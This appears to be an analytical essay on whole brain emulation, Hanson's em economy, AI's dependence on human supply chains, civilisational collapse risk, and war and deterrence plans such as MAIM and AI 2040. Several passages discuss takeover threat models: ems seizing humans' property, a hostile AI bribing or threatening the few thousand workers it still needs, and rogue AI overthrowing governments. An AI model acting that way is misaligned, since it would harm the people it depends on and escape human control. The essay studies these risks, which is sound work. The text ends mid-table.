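Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. The cost per neuron was about $16,000 in 1986 and could approach $1 by 2030, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). At $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $86 billion. Much of the expense has come from people correcting the computer's tracing of each cell. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. AI is rapidly getting better at proofreading, so the total could fall substantially.

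Finding out how a brain learns is much harder than mapping its wiring. A wiring map shows the brain at a single moment, and microscopes that can see individual connections destroy the tissue, so researchers can't watch the same connection change over a week. An emulation whose connections never changed might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a lasting memory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, warns that if an emulation's learning rules were slightly wrong, uploading might produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

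Running the emulation would also be expensive. The same essay estimates that one human brain would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips, mostly to hold the state of its connections in memory. Renting them would cost $40,000 an hour. The chips would have to synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, which limits the emulation to about five times human speed. These figures are rough, and Claude wrote most of the appendices behind them. Special-purpose hardware or a simplified model of the brain might do much better.

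Insect brain emulations could arrive within a decade, but the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human one a few decades away. *A path to human autonomy* is more optimistic, predicting a complete scan of a human brain by the mid-2030s and a working emulation perhaps a couple of years later. Even that is several years after forecasters such as the AI Futures Project expect superhuman AI researchers. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

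### The Age of Em

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out in detail what would happen if emulations came first. He assumes that companies can scan a person, run the copy (an "em") on a computer, train it for a job, and copy it a million times. Competition between copies drives wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. Ems take nearly all the jobs, and the economy doubles in size in less than a month.

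Ordinary humans can no longer earn a wage, but they live comfortably at the edge of the em economy on investments they made before it began. Their share of the world's wealth falls while the total amount they own rises quickly. Suppose the economy doubles every month and a retired couple's savings double every two months. After a year, the economy is 4,096 times larger and the savings are 64 times larger. Savings of $100,000 would have become $6.4 million, but the couple's share of the economy would be 1/64 of what it was. Someone who had lived only on wages would have nothing to invest. Hanson thinks the change could take less than five years once it began, and in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he urges people to secure assets or insurance beforehand.

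Hanson expects the era of ems, or brain emulations, to last a year or two, and doesn't know what would follow. A typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience the era as one or two thousand years.

| Calendar time | Time for an em at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|
| One night (8 hours) | 11 months |
| One day | 2.7 years |
| Five weeks | Nearly a century, about as long as an em's career |
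| One year | 1,000 years |
| Two years | 2,000 years |

If a government took six months to respond to a crisis, five centuries would have passed for the ems. Hanson expects the economy to grow so quickly mostly because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines, and less because ems would think fast.

He also extrapolates from history. In a talk on the book, he says that the forager economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000, and the industrial economy every 15. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two earlier jumps are too few for a precise forecast, but they show that growth can speed up a great deal.

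The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that humans would survive the em era. In Econlib's *The Age of Em* (2016), an exchange with Hanson, he supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, and calculates a risk of about 40% per human year. That figure assumes about a hundred generations per human year, or one every ten em years. With a generation every 25 em years, the risk is 18% in one human year and 33% in two. Either way, a small risk per generation accumulates quickly because so many generations pass in each human year.

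Hanson replies that he offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. He compares humans to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill. The comparison fits ems better than other machines, because ems grow less adaptable with experience and eventually retire too, usually to a slower speed. A working em that let others seize the property of retired humans would have reason to worry about its own. Caplan answers in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that ems would come to see humans as a separate group within a few em generations. He thinks a small population that did no work and owned most of the wealth would be a tempting target.

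Even if all went well, few people would be included through their copies, because most ems would descend from the few hundred people whose copies proved most productive. Everyone else would receive benefits but have no useful work and probably little power. Whether the copies would be the same people as the originals is a separate question.

Hanson's scenario also depends on several assumptions, and some of them now look wrong.

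| What Hanson assumes | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Other AI is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive | AI already does much of the research at leading companies, and no mouse brain has a complete map |
| Ems are much cheaper than human workers | About $40,000 an hour, against $200 for a senior professional |
| A typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed | About 5 times on existing kinds of hardware |
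| Nobody can redesign an emulated mind very much | Unknown |
| Markets are competitive, and governments do little to restrict copying | A political choice |

If ems ran at five times human speed, two calendar years would be only ten years for them. This would remove most of the danger Caplan describes, but also much of the ems' advantage over ordinary workers.

### If superhuman AI comes first

Hanson defended his assumption about AI in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. He argued that brains and artificial software would probably each remain better at some jobs for a long time, because they are so different and mental work is so varied. He called the idea that one team would suddenly invent AGI "pretty crazy", and gave an 80% chance that his book would be a useful guide.

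Hanson was right that no single team would leave all the others behind, since several companies have systems of similar ability. But AI improved across a very wide range of tasks before anyone could faithfully emulate even a worm. Belkin writes in *Lena, or the road not taken* that machine learning, not brain measurement, has led to digital intelligence. Hanson later allowed, in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, that the next great economic transition might come from "more alien forms" of AI.

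Superhuman AI would probably bring brain emulation closer, because it could trace the brain's wiring, design the experiments and improve the simulations. Some steps would still take time. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature, and scientists would want to scan and emulate a mouse before they destroyed a human brain to scan it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a human emulation would take at least six months after AGI if almost everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year.

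In a software explosion, AI could improve enormously during that year. The first emulated person would then need 20,000 chips, enough to run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model of today's size. Better hardware would make emulations cheaper, but it would also make other AI cheaper. There is also no obvious reason why a faithful copy of a human brain, with all its evolved limits, would be the most efficient way to do any particular job.

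Emulation could arrive in time to help if governments first held AI back, perhaps for several years. But emulation research might make such a pause harder. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that scientists would have to build partial emulations first, and that AI developers could learn from these how to build dangerous systems. The LessWrong essay on emulation argues that this effect is small, and estimates that spending $100 million on the research would bring AGI forward by about a day.

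After an intelligence explosion, the main reason to emulate people would be that they wanted to live on in that form. AI might eventually make emulation cheap enough for everyone. Until then, whoever controlled the chips would have to be willing to use them for people whose work they didn't need. To be emulated, people would therefore have to keep some power or depend on the goodwill of those who had it.

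## Whether an intelligence explosion needs a stable civilisation

Whoever controls the chips also depends on other people to make them, keep the power stations running and repair whatever breaks. If war, disease or slow decline stopped that work, the machines would stop soon afterwards, and so would any intelligence explosion. How much this matters depends on when machines could do all the work themselves, and on how likely civilisation is to last until then.

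### What AI progress draws on

Very few factories can make the chips that train and run leading AI models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips (Klingler-Vidra, 2026, *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*). Older figures give Taiwan a smaller share, 68% of world capacity, because they include chips several generations behind the best (van Gerven, *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*). Van Gerven also cites a forecast that this share will fall to 60% in 2027 as other countries add factories. But TSMC's share of contract chipmaking, which means making chips that other companies design, rose to a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*).

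Chips are in short supply even without a disruption. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply", as Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*.

If an earthquake or a blockade closed TSMC's factories, data centres could keep running the chips they had, and AI could keep looking for better algorithms. But those chips would gradually wear out, and software progress would have to continue without the growing supply of compute that has accompanied it so far.

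The chips also need buildings and electricity, which take a lot of capital. By July 2026 the big technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure, and they would probably add $745 billion in 2026 alone (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed over $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases and $1.9 trillion is for equipment, energy, construction and other purchases, including a few unrelated to AI. Alphabet's commitments alone exceed $1 trillion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier.

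Nearly half of Meta's $800 billion is for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, some of which run for 30 years. A company signs a lease like that only if it expects courts to enforce contracts and money to keep some of its value into the 2050s. Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than their businesses bring in, which leaves them less cash to draw on in a crisis. A financial crash could therefore slow AI down even if all the chips still worked.

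Skilled people are harder to replace than money. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Tivy similarly thinks software would collapse if the culture that maintains it did.

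### When machines could run without people

In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test for when this dependence ends. If every human suddenly died and AI systems could still keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely, they would have a self-sustaining machine economy. They would need robots to maintain the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. They would also have to cope with problems nobody had planned for, such as a solar storm or a shortage of a raw material.

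Before that point, a collapse of human society would stop the machines too. This gives people some protection, since an AI that killed everyone would also cut off its own electricity. After that point, a collapse would no longer protect anyone from displacement, because the machines could keep running. The human survivors would also have less to bargain with than before.

Machines could pass Cotra's test without being efficient. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, she uses "adequacy" for the stage at which machines can barely keep an industry going without people. If people disappeared at that stage, output would fall catastrophically, but not to zero. At "parity", losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. She expects AI research to pass through these stages before AI production does, because production includes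 mining, construction and power as well as computing.

Cotra thinks a self-sustaining machine economy could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks existing robots are held back mainly by poor brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand can feel how hard it is gripping and heal after a cut, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is of little use. He also remembers visiting a company in Virginia whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere and needed no obvious breakthrough. Six years later the company had grown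 a lot, but the robots were still not everywhere.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and puts production of humanoid robots at between thousands and tens of thousands. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 20 million by the end of Cotra's ten years. That would be roughly enough if each robot could replace one worker and none wore out. Robots could work through the night, but the machine economy would also be much larger by then and need more workers.

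A faster expansion is possible. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* points out that a humanoid robot uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, and the car industry already produces tens of millions of vehicles a year. It also argues that robots don't need humanlike hands if engineers redesign the work around them, for example by mounting a drill directly on a robot's arm. Cotra adds that superintelligence might skip conventional robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines closer to living cells, though nobody knows how to build them.

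Cotra's reply weakens Lee's point about unwritten knowledge. Chip companies would profit from training AI on what their workers know, and a sufficiently able AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee's point about scattered jobs is harder to answer. Even if 99% of mining is automated, somebody at a mine in Chile still has to do the other 1%, and the same is true of thousands of other places that the chip industry relies on. Ten years looks optimistic unless superintelligence arrives early and greatly speeds up robotics. But Lee's 50 years looks too long, since AI research has recently moved faster than most forecasters expected.

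AI would probably need only a small number of people well before it needed none. Cotra and Lee both think AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces before robots could replace them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts a stage of AI-directed human labour, because this requires advances in AI's thinking but not in robotics. People would then have plenty of work but little power. Cotra worries most about the point at which AI needs only a few thousand people, because a hostile AI might be able to bribe or threaten that many.

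### Hanson's race against decline

Robin Hanson fears that civilisation might start to fail before machines get that far. His argument begins with cultural evolution, in which people copy one another's habits and successful habits spread. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says this process needs many separate cultures and strong penalties for bad habits. It also needs circumstances and the cultures themselves to change slowly enough for selection to keep up.

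He argues that the world had all of these in 1700, when it contained hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each of perhaps a thousand people living close to starvation. If a village adopted a harmful marriage custom, it shrank and its neighbours absorbed it. Since then, governments have merged the villages into one or two hundred national cultures, and the world's elites have become very similar. Famine and war rarely destroy a culture any more, while the economy changes far faster than it did in farming times. Companies still compete, so business practices keep improving. But Hanson thinks that norms shared by whole societies, such as those about marriage and children, now change with nothing to correct harmful shifts. He calls this cultural drift, and his main evidence for it is low fertility.

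A society needs slightly more than two children per woman to keep its population steady. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks how much innovation the world has left if its population peaks in about 30 years and then declines. He assumes that the economy shrinks with the population and that the pace of innovation is proportional to the size of the economy.

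Suppose the economy doubles every *D* years until the peak and afterwards halves every *H* years. Even if the decline lasts forever, it produces only a finite amount in total, equal to *H*/ln 2 times the yearly output at the peak. A growing economy would produce the same amount in a limited number of years, *T*. Setting the two totals equal gives

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson takes *D* as 23.9 years and adds the 30 years before the peak.

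| Children per woman | Time for the economy to halve | Innovation left, in years of growth at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 |
| About 1.77 | 120 years | 92 |

(Hanson gives 1.68 in the last row, but 1.77 fits the replacement rate of 2.1 that his other two figures imply.)

Human-level AI would have to be developed with that amount of innovation, or it would be delayed until the population recovered, perhaps many centuries later. If it came in time, machines could replace the missing people and growth could continue. Hanson thought that developing it in time would be quite a challenge. AI Impacts, a research group, records his older view that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which would have made this very hard to do.

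### Growth with fewer people

The economics behind this comes largely from Charles Jones of Stanford. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from the idea that people discover things and that everyone can use a discovery once somebody has made it. In his simplest model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If the population falls by a fixed percentage each year, growth falls by the same percentage each year, and all future growth adds up to a finite amount. Income per person then levels off at

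y* = y₀ × e^(g/η)

where y₀ is income today, *g* is its present growth rate and *η* is the rate at which population falls. If both rates are 1% a year, income ends up about 2.7 times as high as today. Jones also considers the more realistic case in which ideas get harder to find, and there income ends up only 60–90% higher. He calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

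The damage comes from a shrinking population, not a small one. In the version of the model where everyone can contribute ideas, a steady population keeps finding new ideas and income keeps rising, though perhaps more and more slowly. If AI can do research, the relevant population also includes machines, so a fall in the number of people would not stop growth as long as the number of AI researchers rose fast enough.

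Jones's result supports Hanson's claim that innovation would fade, but it does not predict the fall of civilisation. In Jones's model, the last people alive are richer than people today. Hanson needs further assumptions to predict collapse. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, also on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that a shrinking society would have more retired people to support and would lose economies of scale. It might repair old systems at growing expense instead of replacing them, and a gloomier public might fight more. These effects are plausible, but Jones's model does not include them. Hanson also acknowledges that a smaller population would inherit more buildings and machines per person.

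### Doubts about cultural drift

Hanson's interviewer, Ivan, thinks the claim about innovation is the weakest part of the argument. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, on his blog Nothing Human, he notes that the United Nations expects population to peak around 2080, later than Hanson supposes, and he distrusts extending such trends another century or two. He also points out that invention has always been very uneven. Britain started the Industrial Revolution with a fairly small population, so population size can't be the only thing that matters. Jones himself wrote that his results "are not a forecast".

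Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, are also less worried. Boyd argues that universities and laboratories have made discovery much less dependent on population than it was when villagers improved their tools by chance. He would worry about a world of 100,000 people, but 10 billion seems like plenty to him. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. This dismisses Boyd too quickly, because better institutions could change how many ideas each person produces, which Jones's simple models hold fixed apart from ideas getting harder to find. But institutions also need researchers. *Ultimate Resource Peaking*, a paper on the world's supply of innovators, finds that output per researcher seems to be dropping as researchers get older.

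Readers of Overcoming Bias raise a different objection. Some groups, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, still have many children, and if they keep growing while everyone else shrinks, the world's population will eventually recover. Jones mentions this possibility but leaves it for a broader study. Hanson accepts that such groups would probably repopulate the world, but he expects this to take centuries and doubts that their descendants would value open inquiry as much. The recovery would prevent extinction but come too late for anyone who needs AI this century.

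Low fertility may also have simpler causes than a breakdown in cultural evolution. Contraception lets couples choose how many children to have, pensions make parents less dependent on their children in old age, and many women prefer careers that earlier societies denied them. Hanson would call these changes maladaptive because they reduce the number of descendants. But a habit can be good for the people who have it even if it leaves fewer of them. Someone who prefers a smaller population of freer people has no reason to call low fertility a failure, though they might still worry about how to fund pensions.

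These disputes matter less than they did when Hanson expected AI to be a century away. Even Lee's median of 50 years for a fully self-sustaining machine economy is slightly shorter than the shortest deadline in the table. Keeping innovation going would require much less than such an economy, because AI would only have to replace the missing researchers. It already does a substantial share of the research at leading AI companies. Population decline could still matter if AI progress stalled for decades.

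In his Overcoming Bias post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson writes that he too is "a bit more optimistic about solving cultural drift" if broadly human-level AI, or ems, come "before our current civilization falls". He argues that people resist letting markets decide how to marry or raise children, but might let markets shape the world of AIs. Competition among AIs could then restore the selection that human culture has lost. He thinks this would fail if people loved AIs enough to shield them from competition, or feared them enough to force them to copy human culture.

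This optimism is about civilisation and not necessarily about people, because Hanson's remedy could save innovation while ending human influence over it. One reader asks why anyone would want AI cultures to adapt in this way, since the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether. That is close to the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which competition pushes every company to remove people from its decisions.

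### War, disease and dangerous inventions

Population decline would take generations to damage the supply chain, but a nuclear war could wreck it in a day. Smoke from burning cities could also block enough sunlight to ruin harvests in countries that no missile had hit. A pandemic could do as much harm by killing people or frightening them away from power stations and ports.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers dangers from technologies that do not exist yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by baking sand in a microwave oven. Physicists could not have known in advance that bombs would need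 rare materials and large factories, so humanity was partly lucky. He hypothesises that, with enough further progress, some invention will make devastation extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another.

Besides weapons that any individual can make, Bostrom's black balls include technologies that tempt powerful states to strike first, and ones that give millions of people a small reason to do something that is ruinous when everybody does it. He suggests that far more extensive surveillance and global government might reduce the danger, but recognises that both could be terrible if the wrong people controlled them.

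If Bostrom is right, preserving today's order is not enough, because even a peaceful civilisation may eventually invent a technology that destroys it. An intelligence explosion would speed up invention and so could bring that technology sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse list highly destructive technologies among the main challenges of such rapid progress. AI might also improve defences, for example by speeding up vaccine development, but an attacker needs only one weakness, while defenders have to build and distribute protection for billions of people.

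These disasters would also affect machines differently, depending on whether the machines still needed people.

| Disaster | While machines need people | Once machines can sustain themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills most people | Power stations and chip factories stop, and AI stops with them | Machines carry on largely unharmed |
| Nuclear war | Both lose most of what they need | Machines may recover if enough factories and robots survive |
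| Long population decline | Innovation slows unless AI does the research | Little effect on machines |

A pandemic is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on AI's dependence on humans as a safeguard. While AI still depends on people, a severe enough pandemic would halt the intelligence explosion. Once it no longer does, the same disease could kill people without stopping the explosion.

### Whether collapse would cancel the transition

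Human extinction would end the transition to advanced AI if it came before machines could sustain themselves. A collapse with survivors would more likely delay it. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans within a few years, yet Europe's states, towns and universities survived. Modern industry is more fragile in one respect, because a medieval town could make most of what it needed, while no country today can make an advanced chip alone.

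The delay could last anywhere from years to centuries. Losing TSMC's factories while the rest of the world stayed intact might cause a delay of years, or decades if the people who ran them died too. In Hanson's slow decline, innovation would restart only after the economy had grown back to its former size, and later still if people had lost the habit of inventing.

Survivors would have some advantages over the people who built the first industrial society. They would have libraries and scrap metal, and they would know that computers and AI were possible. They might have saved copies of trained models. With enough working computers, they could run them without repeating the research and use them to learn how to rebuild other technology. But digital storage decays within decades unless somebody copies the data, and the first industrial society used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest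 to reach.

People who rebuilt after a collapse would probably make the same decision about AI, because faster research and cheaper labour would still be attractive. They might decide differently, especially if they blamed technology for the collapse. For people alive today, it hardly matters whether the collapse cancels the transition or delays it by 300 years, because either way they would avoid displacement by machines but lose most of what they hoped to keep.

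### The chance of getting through

How much stability matters depends on timing. If each year carries a chance *p* of an event that stops civilisation, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is (1 − p)^n. Nobody knows *p*, so the rates below are only illustrations.

| Yearly chance of a civilisation-stopping event | Chance of getting through 3 years | 14 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |
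| 1% | 97% | 87% | 37% |
| 3% | 91% | 65% | 5% |

Three years matches the shortest current forecasts for AGI, fourteen years reaches 2040, and a hundred is the minimum on Hanson's older view. If the risk of collapse is 1% a year, civilisation would very probably survive three years but probably not a hundred. Halving the yearly risk to 0.5% would improve the odds by less than two percentage points over three years, but by about 24 points over a century. Stability therefore makes a large difference to whether AGI arrives only if AGI is far off. A 3% chance of collapse over three years would still be an appalling risk for other reasons.

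The dangerous period lasts beyond AGI until the machines can sustain themselves, because a collapse before then could stop them. If the risk of collapse is 1% a year, the chance of reaching that point is 90% on Cotra's figure of ten years and 61% on Lee's figure of 50. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 but agrees with Lee about robots should still care a good deal about stability.

If survivors always rebuild, repeated attempts raise the long-run odds of success. If each attempt takes a century and has a 37% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 75%. On these assumptions, collapse mainly changes when the transition happens and who is alive to see it.

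A constant yearly risk is a simplification, because real risks rise and fall. The danger of nuclear war was far higher in October 1962 than in an ordinary month. Crises also tend to arrive together, because a war can bring famine and disease. Population decline does not fit the formula, since it does little harm for decades and then gets steadily worse. Events also vary in severity, and a blockade of Taiwan could delay AI for years without coming close to ending civilisation.

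Uncertainty about the yearly risk also matters over long periods. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, and the chance of surviving three years remains 97%. But the chance of surviving a century rises from 37% to about 53%, because civilisation would probably survive at the lower rate. The lowest survival figure in the 1% row is therefore the least reliable.

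The most serious problem is that risk may depend on how much people invent rather than how many years pass. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that AI could compress a century of progress into a few years, it could also compress much of a century's danger. In the extreme case where all the risk comes from new inventions, a decade with a century's worth of them would have the same 37% chance of ending well as the century it replaced. A short wait for AGI would still be fairly safe, but the years just after it arrived might not be.

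## Whether the transition would cause war, and plans to slow it

The years around AGI could be dangerous even if nobody invents a new weapon, because the prospect of superintelligence gives governments a reason to fight. A country that expects a rival to become unbeatable may prefer a war now to a hopeless one later. Ordinary people might also resist giving machines power, since they never agreed to it.

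### Why a state might strike first

Suppose two countries are competing over something worth 100 points, and a war would cost each of them 20. They are evenly matched today, so each expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from fighting. One of them is about to build superintelligence, which will cut the other's chance of winning to 10%. The weaker country would then expect 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 from fighting, so it would have to accept almost any terms. It does better to attack now unless it expects at least 30 from waiting.

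A peaceful, even split would suit both countries better than war. But the leading country can't credibly promise one, because nothing would force it to keep its word once it had superintelligence. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can lead to war between governments that both want peace. To prevent that, an agreement has to stop either side from getting too far ahead, or leave the other side able to punish it for trying.

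The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), expects major powers to act if they believe an adversary is developing a decisive advantage. In the online edition, he adds that the race to AGI may well end in a world war. *The Singleton Paradox*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes the later danger of war between countries that already let an AI make their central decisions and countries still trying to build one.

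The advantage might be smaller than governments fear. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that rogue AI would find it much harder to overthrow governments by force than many AI safety researchers suppose. If a government armed with AI would face the same difficulty, its rivals have less reason to panic. But a leader's mistaken belief that the other side is about to win could start a war as easily as a correct one.

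### A handover that nobody voted for

The philosopher Émile Torres is more concerned with the public. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres answers two groups who expect superintelligence to take charge. One group welcomes machines as humanity's replacement. Elon Musk, for example, wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer). The other group hopes that trustworthy machines will run a utopia on people's behalf, a view Torres attributes to *AI 2040*.

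Torres argues that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want either outcome, and that supporters have not thought hard about how a human-run world would turn into an AI-run one. Torres also doubts that people would change their minds if they knew more about the promised paradise. If so, supporters would have to impose the change on billions of people who objected, some of whom might fight. Torres offers this as a hypothesis and endorses only debate and persuasion.

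Surveys support the weaker claim that most Americans want caution. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Aguirre runs, polled 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe and controllable, or wanted none ever, while only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. Some of the 64% would presumably accept superhuman AI once they thought it was safe. Opinion also varies by country. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China said that AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans.

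Neither figure measures support for rule by AI, which is probably much lower. Torres is therefore likely right that most people would reject it if asked today, though "almost all" goes beyond the evidence.

Disapproval of the handover would not necessarily lead to war. People put up with many governments they dislike, and a population that was rapidly getting richer might put up with this one. Opponents would need at least part of an army, so the most likely fight is between governments that accept the handover and governments that refuse it. Resistance would be easier while armies still consisted of people.

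*AI 2040* has more than a dozen supplements on matters such as inspecting data centres and paying people who lose their jobs, so the complaint that supporters have ignored the transition does not apply to it. The day after its release, Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, published *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* (2026), in which he says that the group still has "tons of uncertainty" and lists questions for others to investigate.

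Torres has a better case on consent. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts that soon after she moved to San Francisco, an employee of a leading AI company casually told her he expected AI to rule over people permanently. He didn't prefer this, but he feared that otherwise everyone would die. Teslo finds it hard to see how most people would get to agree to such an arrangement, or what democracy would mean afterwards.

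### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country that can sabotage its rival's AI project can avoid falling behind without starting a full war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

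MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence, in which a country that launches its missiles can expect missiles in return. Under MAIM, a country that tries to get superintelligence for itself can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. They could begin by spying and secretly interfering with training, go on to cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. To keep the conflict from escalating, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond and to build data centres far from cities.

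The threat works only if rivals can tell when to carry it out. A missile launch is visible from space, but a software explosion could happen in existing data centres that would look much the same from outside. Spies and disgruntled employees might report it, though perhaps not quickly enough. The AI Futures Project's default forecast leaves only two months between AI that outperforms top human experts and superintelligence, according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*. There is also no obvious line between a bid for dominance and ordinary commercial research, since the same model might write a company's software and design its own successor.

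Carrying out the threat could be as dangerous as not carrying it out. A cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks, because the company would have backup copies of its models. Bombing would do more damage, but bombing a nuclear power's most valuable factories could start the war the policy is meant to prevent. If the target's leaders don't believe anyone would take that risk, the threat won't deter them. They could also gain time by burying or scattering their data centres.

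Sabotage might still discourage a government that was undecided about racing ahead, but it can only delay superintelligence. Somebody would have to use the delay to make superintelligence safe, and scientists would find it hard to cooperate while their countries were sabotaging each other's laboratories.

### The deal in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project wants to replace this standoff with an agreement. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is mainly a recommendation. The group says it doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but thinks the effects it describes would follow if they did. According to the group's announcement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in this scenario without the agreement. Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the aim is to spread its development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

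| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | America and China agree not to race to superintelligence, and then stop training new models while they work out the rules |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a limit on capability that both countries raise together, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders |
| 2033 | The American government starts paying every citizen a dividend of $25,000 a year |
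| Mid-2030s | Progress pauses at about the level of the best human experts, while AI works on alignment |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have jobs |
| 2040 | People give aligned AI the final say over weapons and coups, and an intelligence explosion follows |

The two governments don't trust each other, so each has to be able to check what the other is doing. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Few companies design and make AI chips, so governments can require them to supply only licensed customers. Most existing chips are in very large data centres, and inspectors could use sales records to find many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would then move its chips to sites that the other could monitor with equipment that would take a year or two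 to develop.

That leaves 1.5% for a secret project. In the comments on *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, a defender of the plan argues that such a project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal, and would struggle to use the best legal models without anyone noticing. Alexander says a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is one reason the pause is not meant to last indefinitely. Another is that arms treaties tend not to last. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and the treaties that limited American and Russian missiles ended after about three decades.

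Companies would have to publish their research but not their trained models, because a secret project could copy the models. Publication would let outsiders look for dangerous methods and make racing less profitable, because competitors would quickly learn whatever a company discovers. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *ai 2040 plan a* replies that being first would still be worth something. Another points out that governments can't make published methods secret again if the policy turns out to be a mistake.

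The most unusual part of the plan is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada, and America would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Both countries would lose most of the computing power they had added since the deal, so neither could use it to race ahead. Hendrycks complained in the same discussion that this is a special case of MAIM, which should have been credited. One difference is that each side would destroy its own chips, which is less likely to start a war than bombing the other side's.

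### Whether the deal could make things worse

Tom Davidson, who estimated *r* for the software loop, thinks the plan could make an intelligence explosion much faster. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he notes that the deal holds back software while the supply of chips keeps growing. Compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The last row below applies the same rule to a case where nearly all the chips are gone.

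| When the deal collapses | Compute, relative to the start | Speed of the explosion | Length, if it would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
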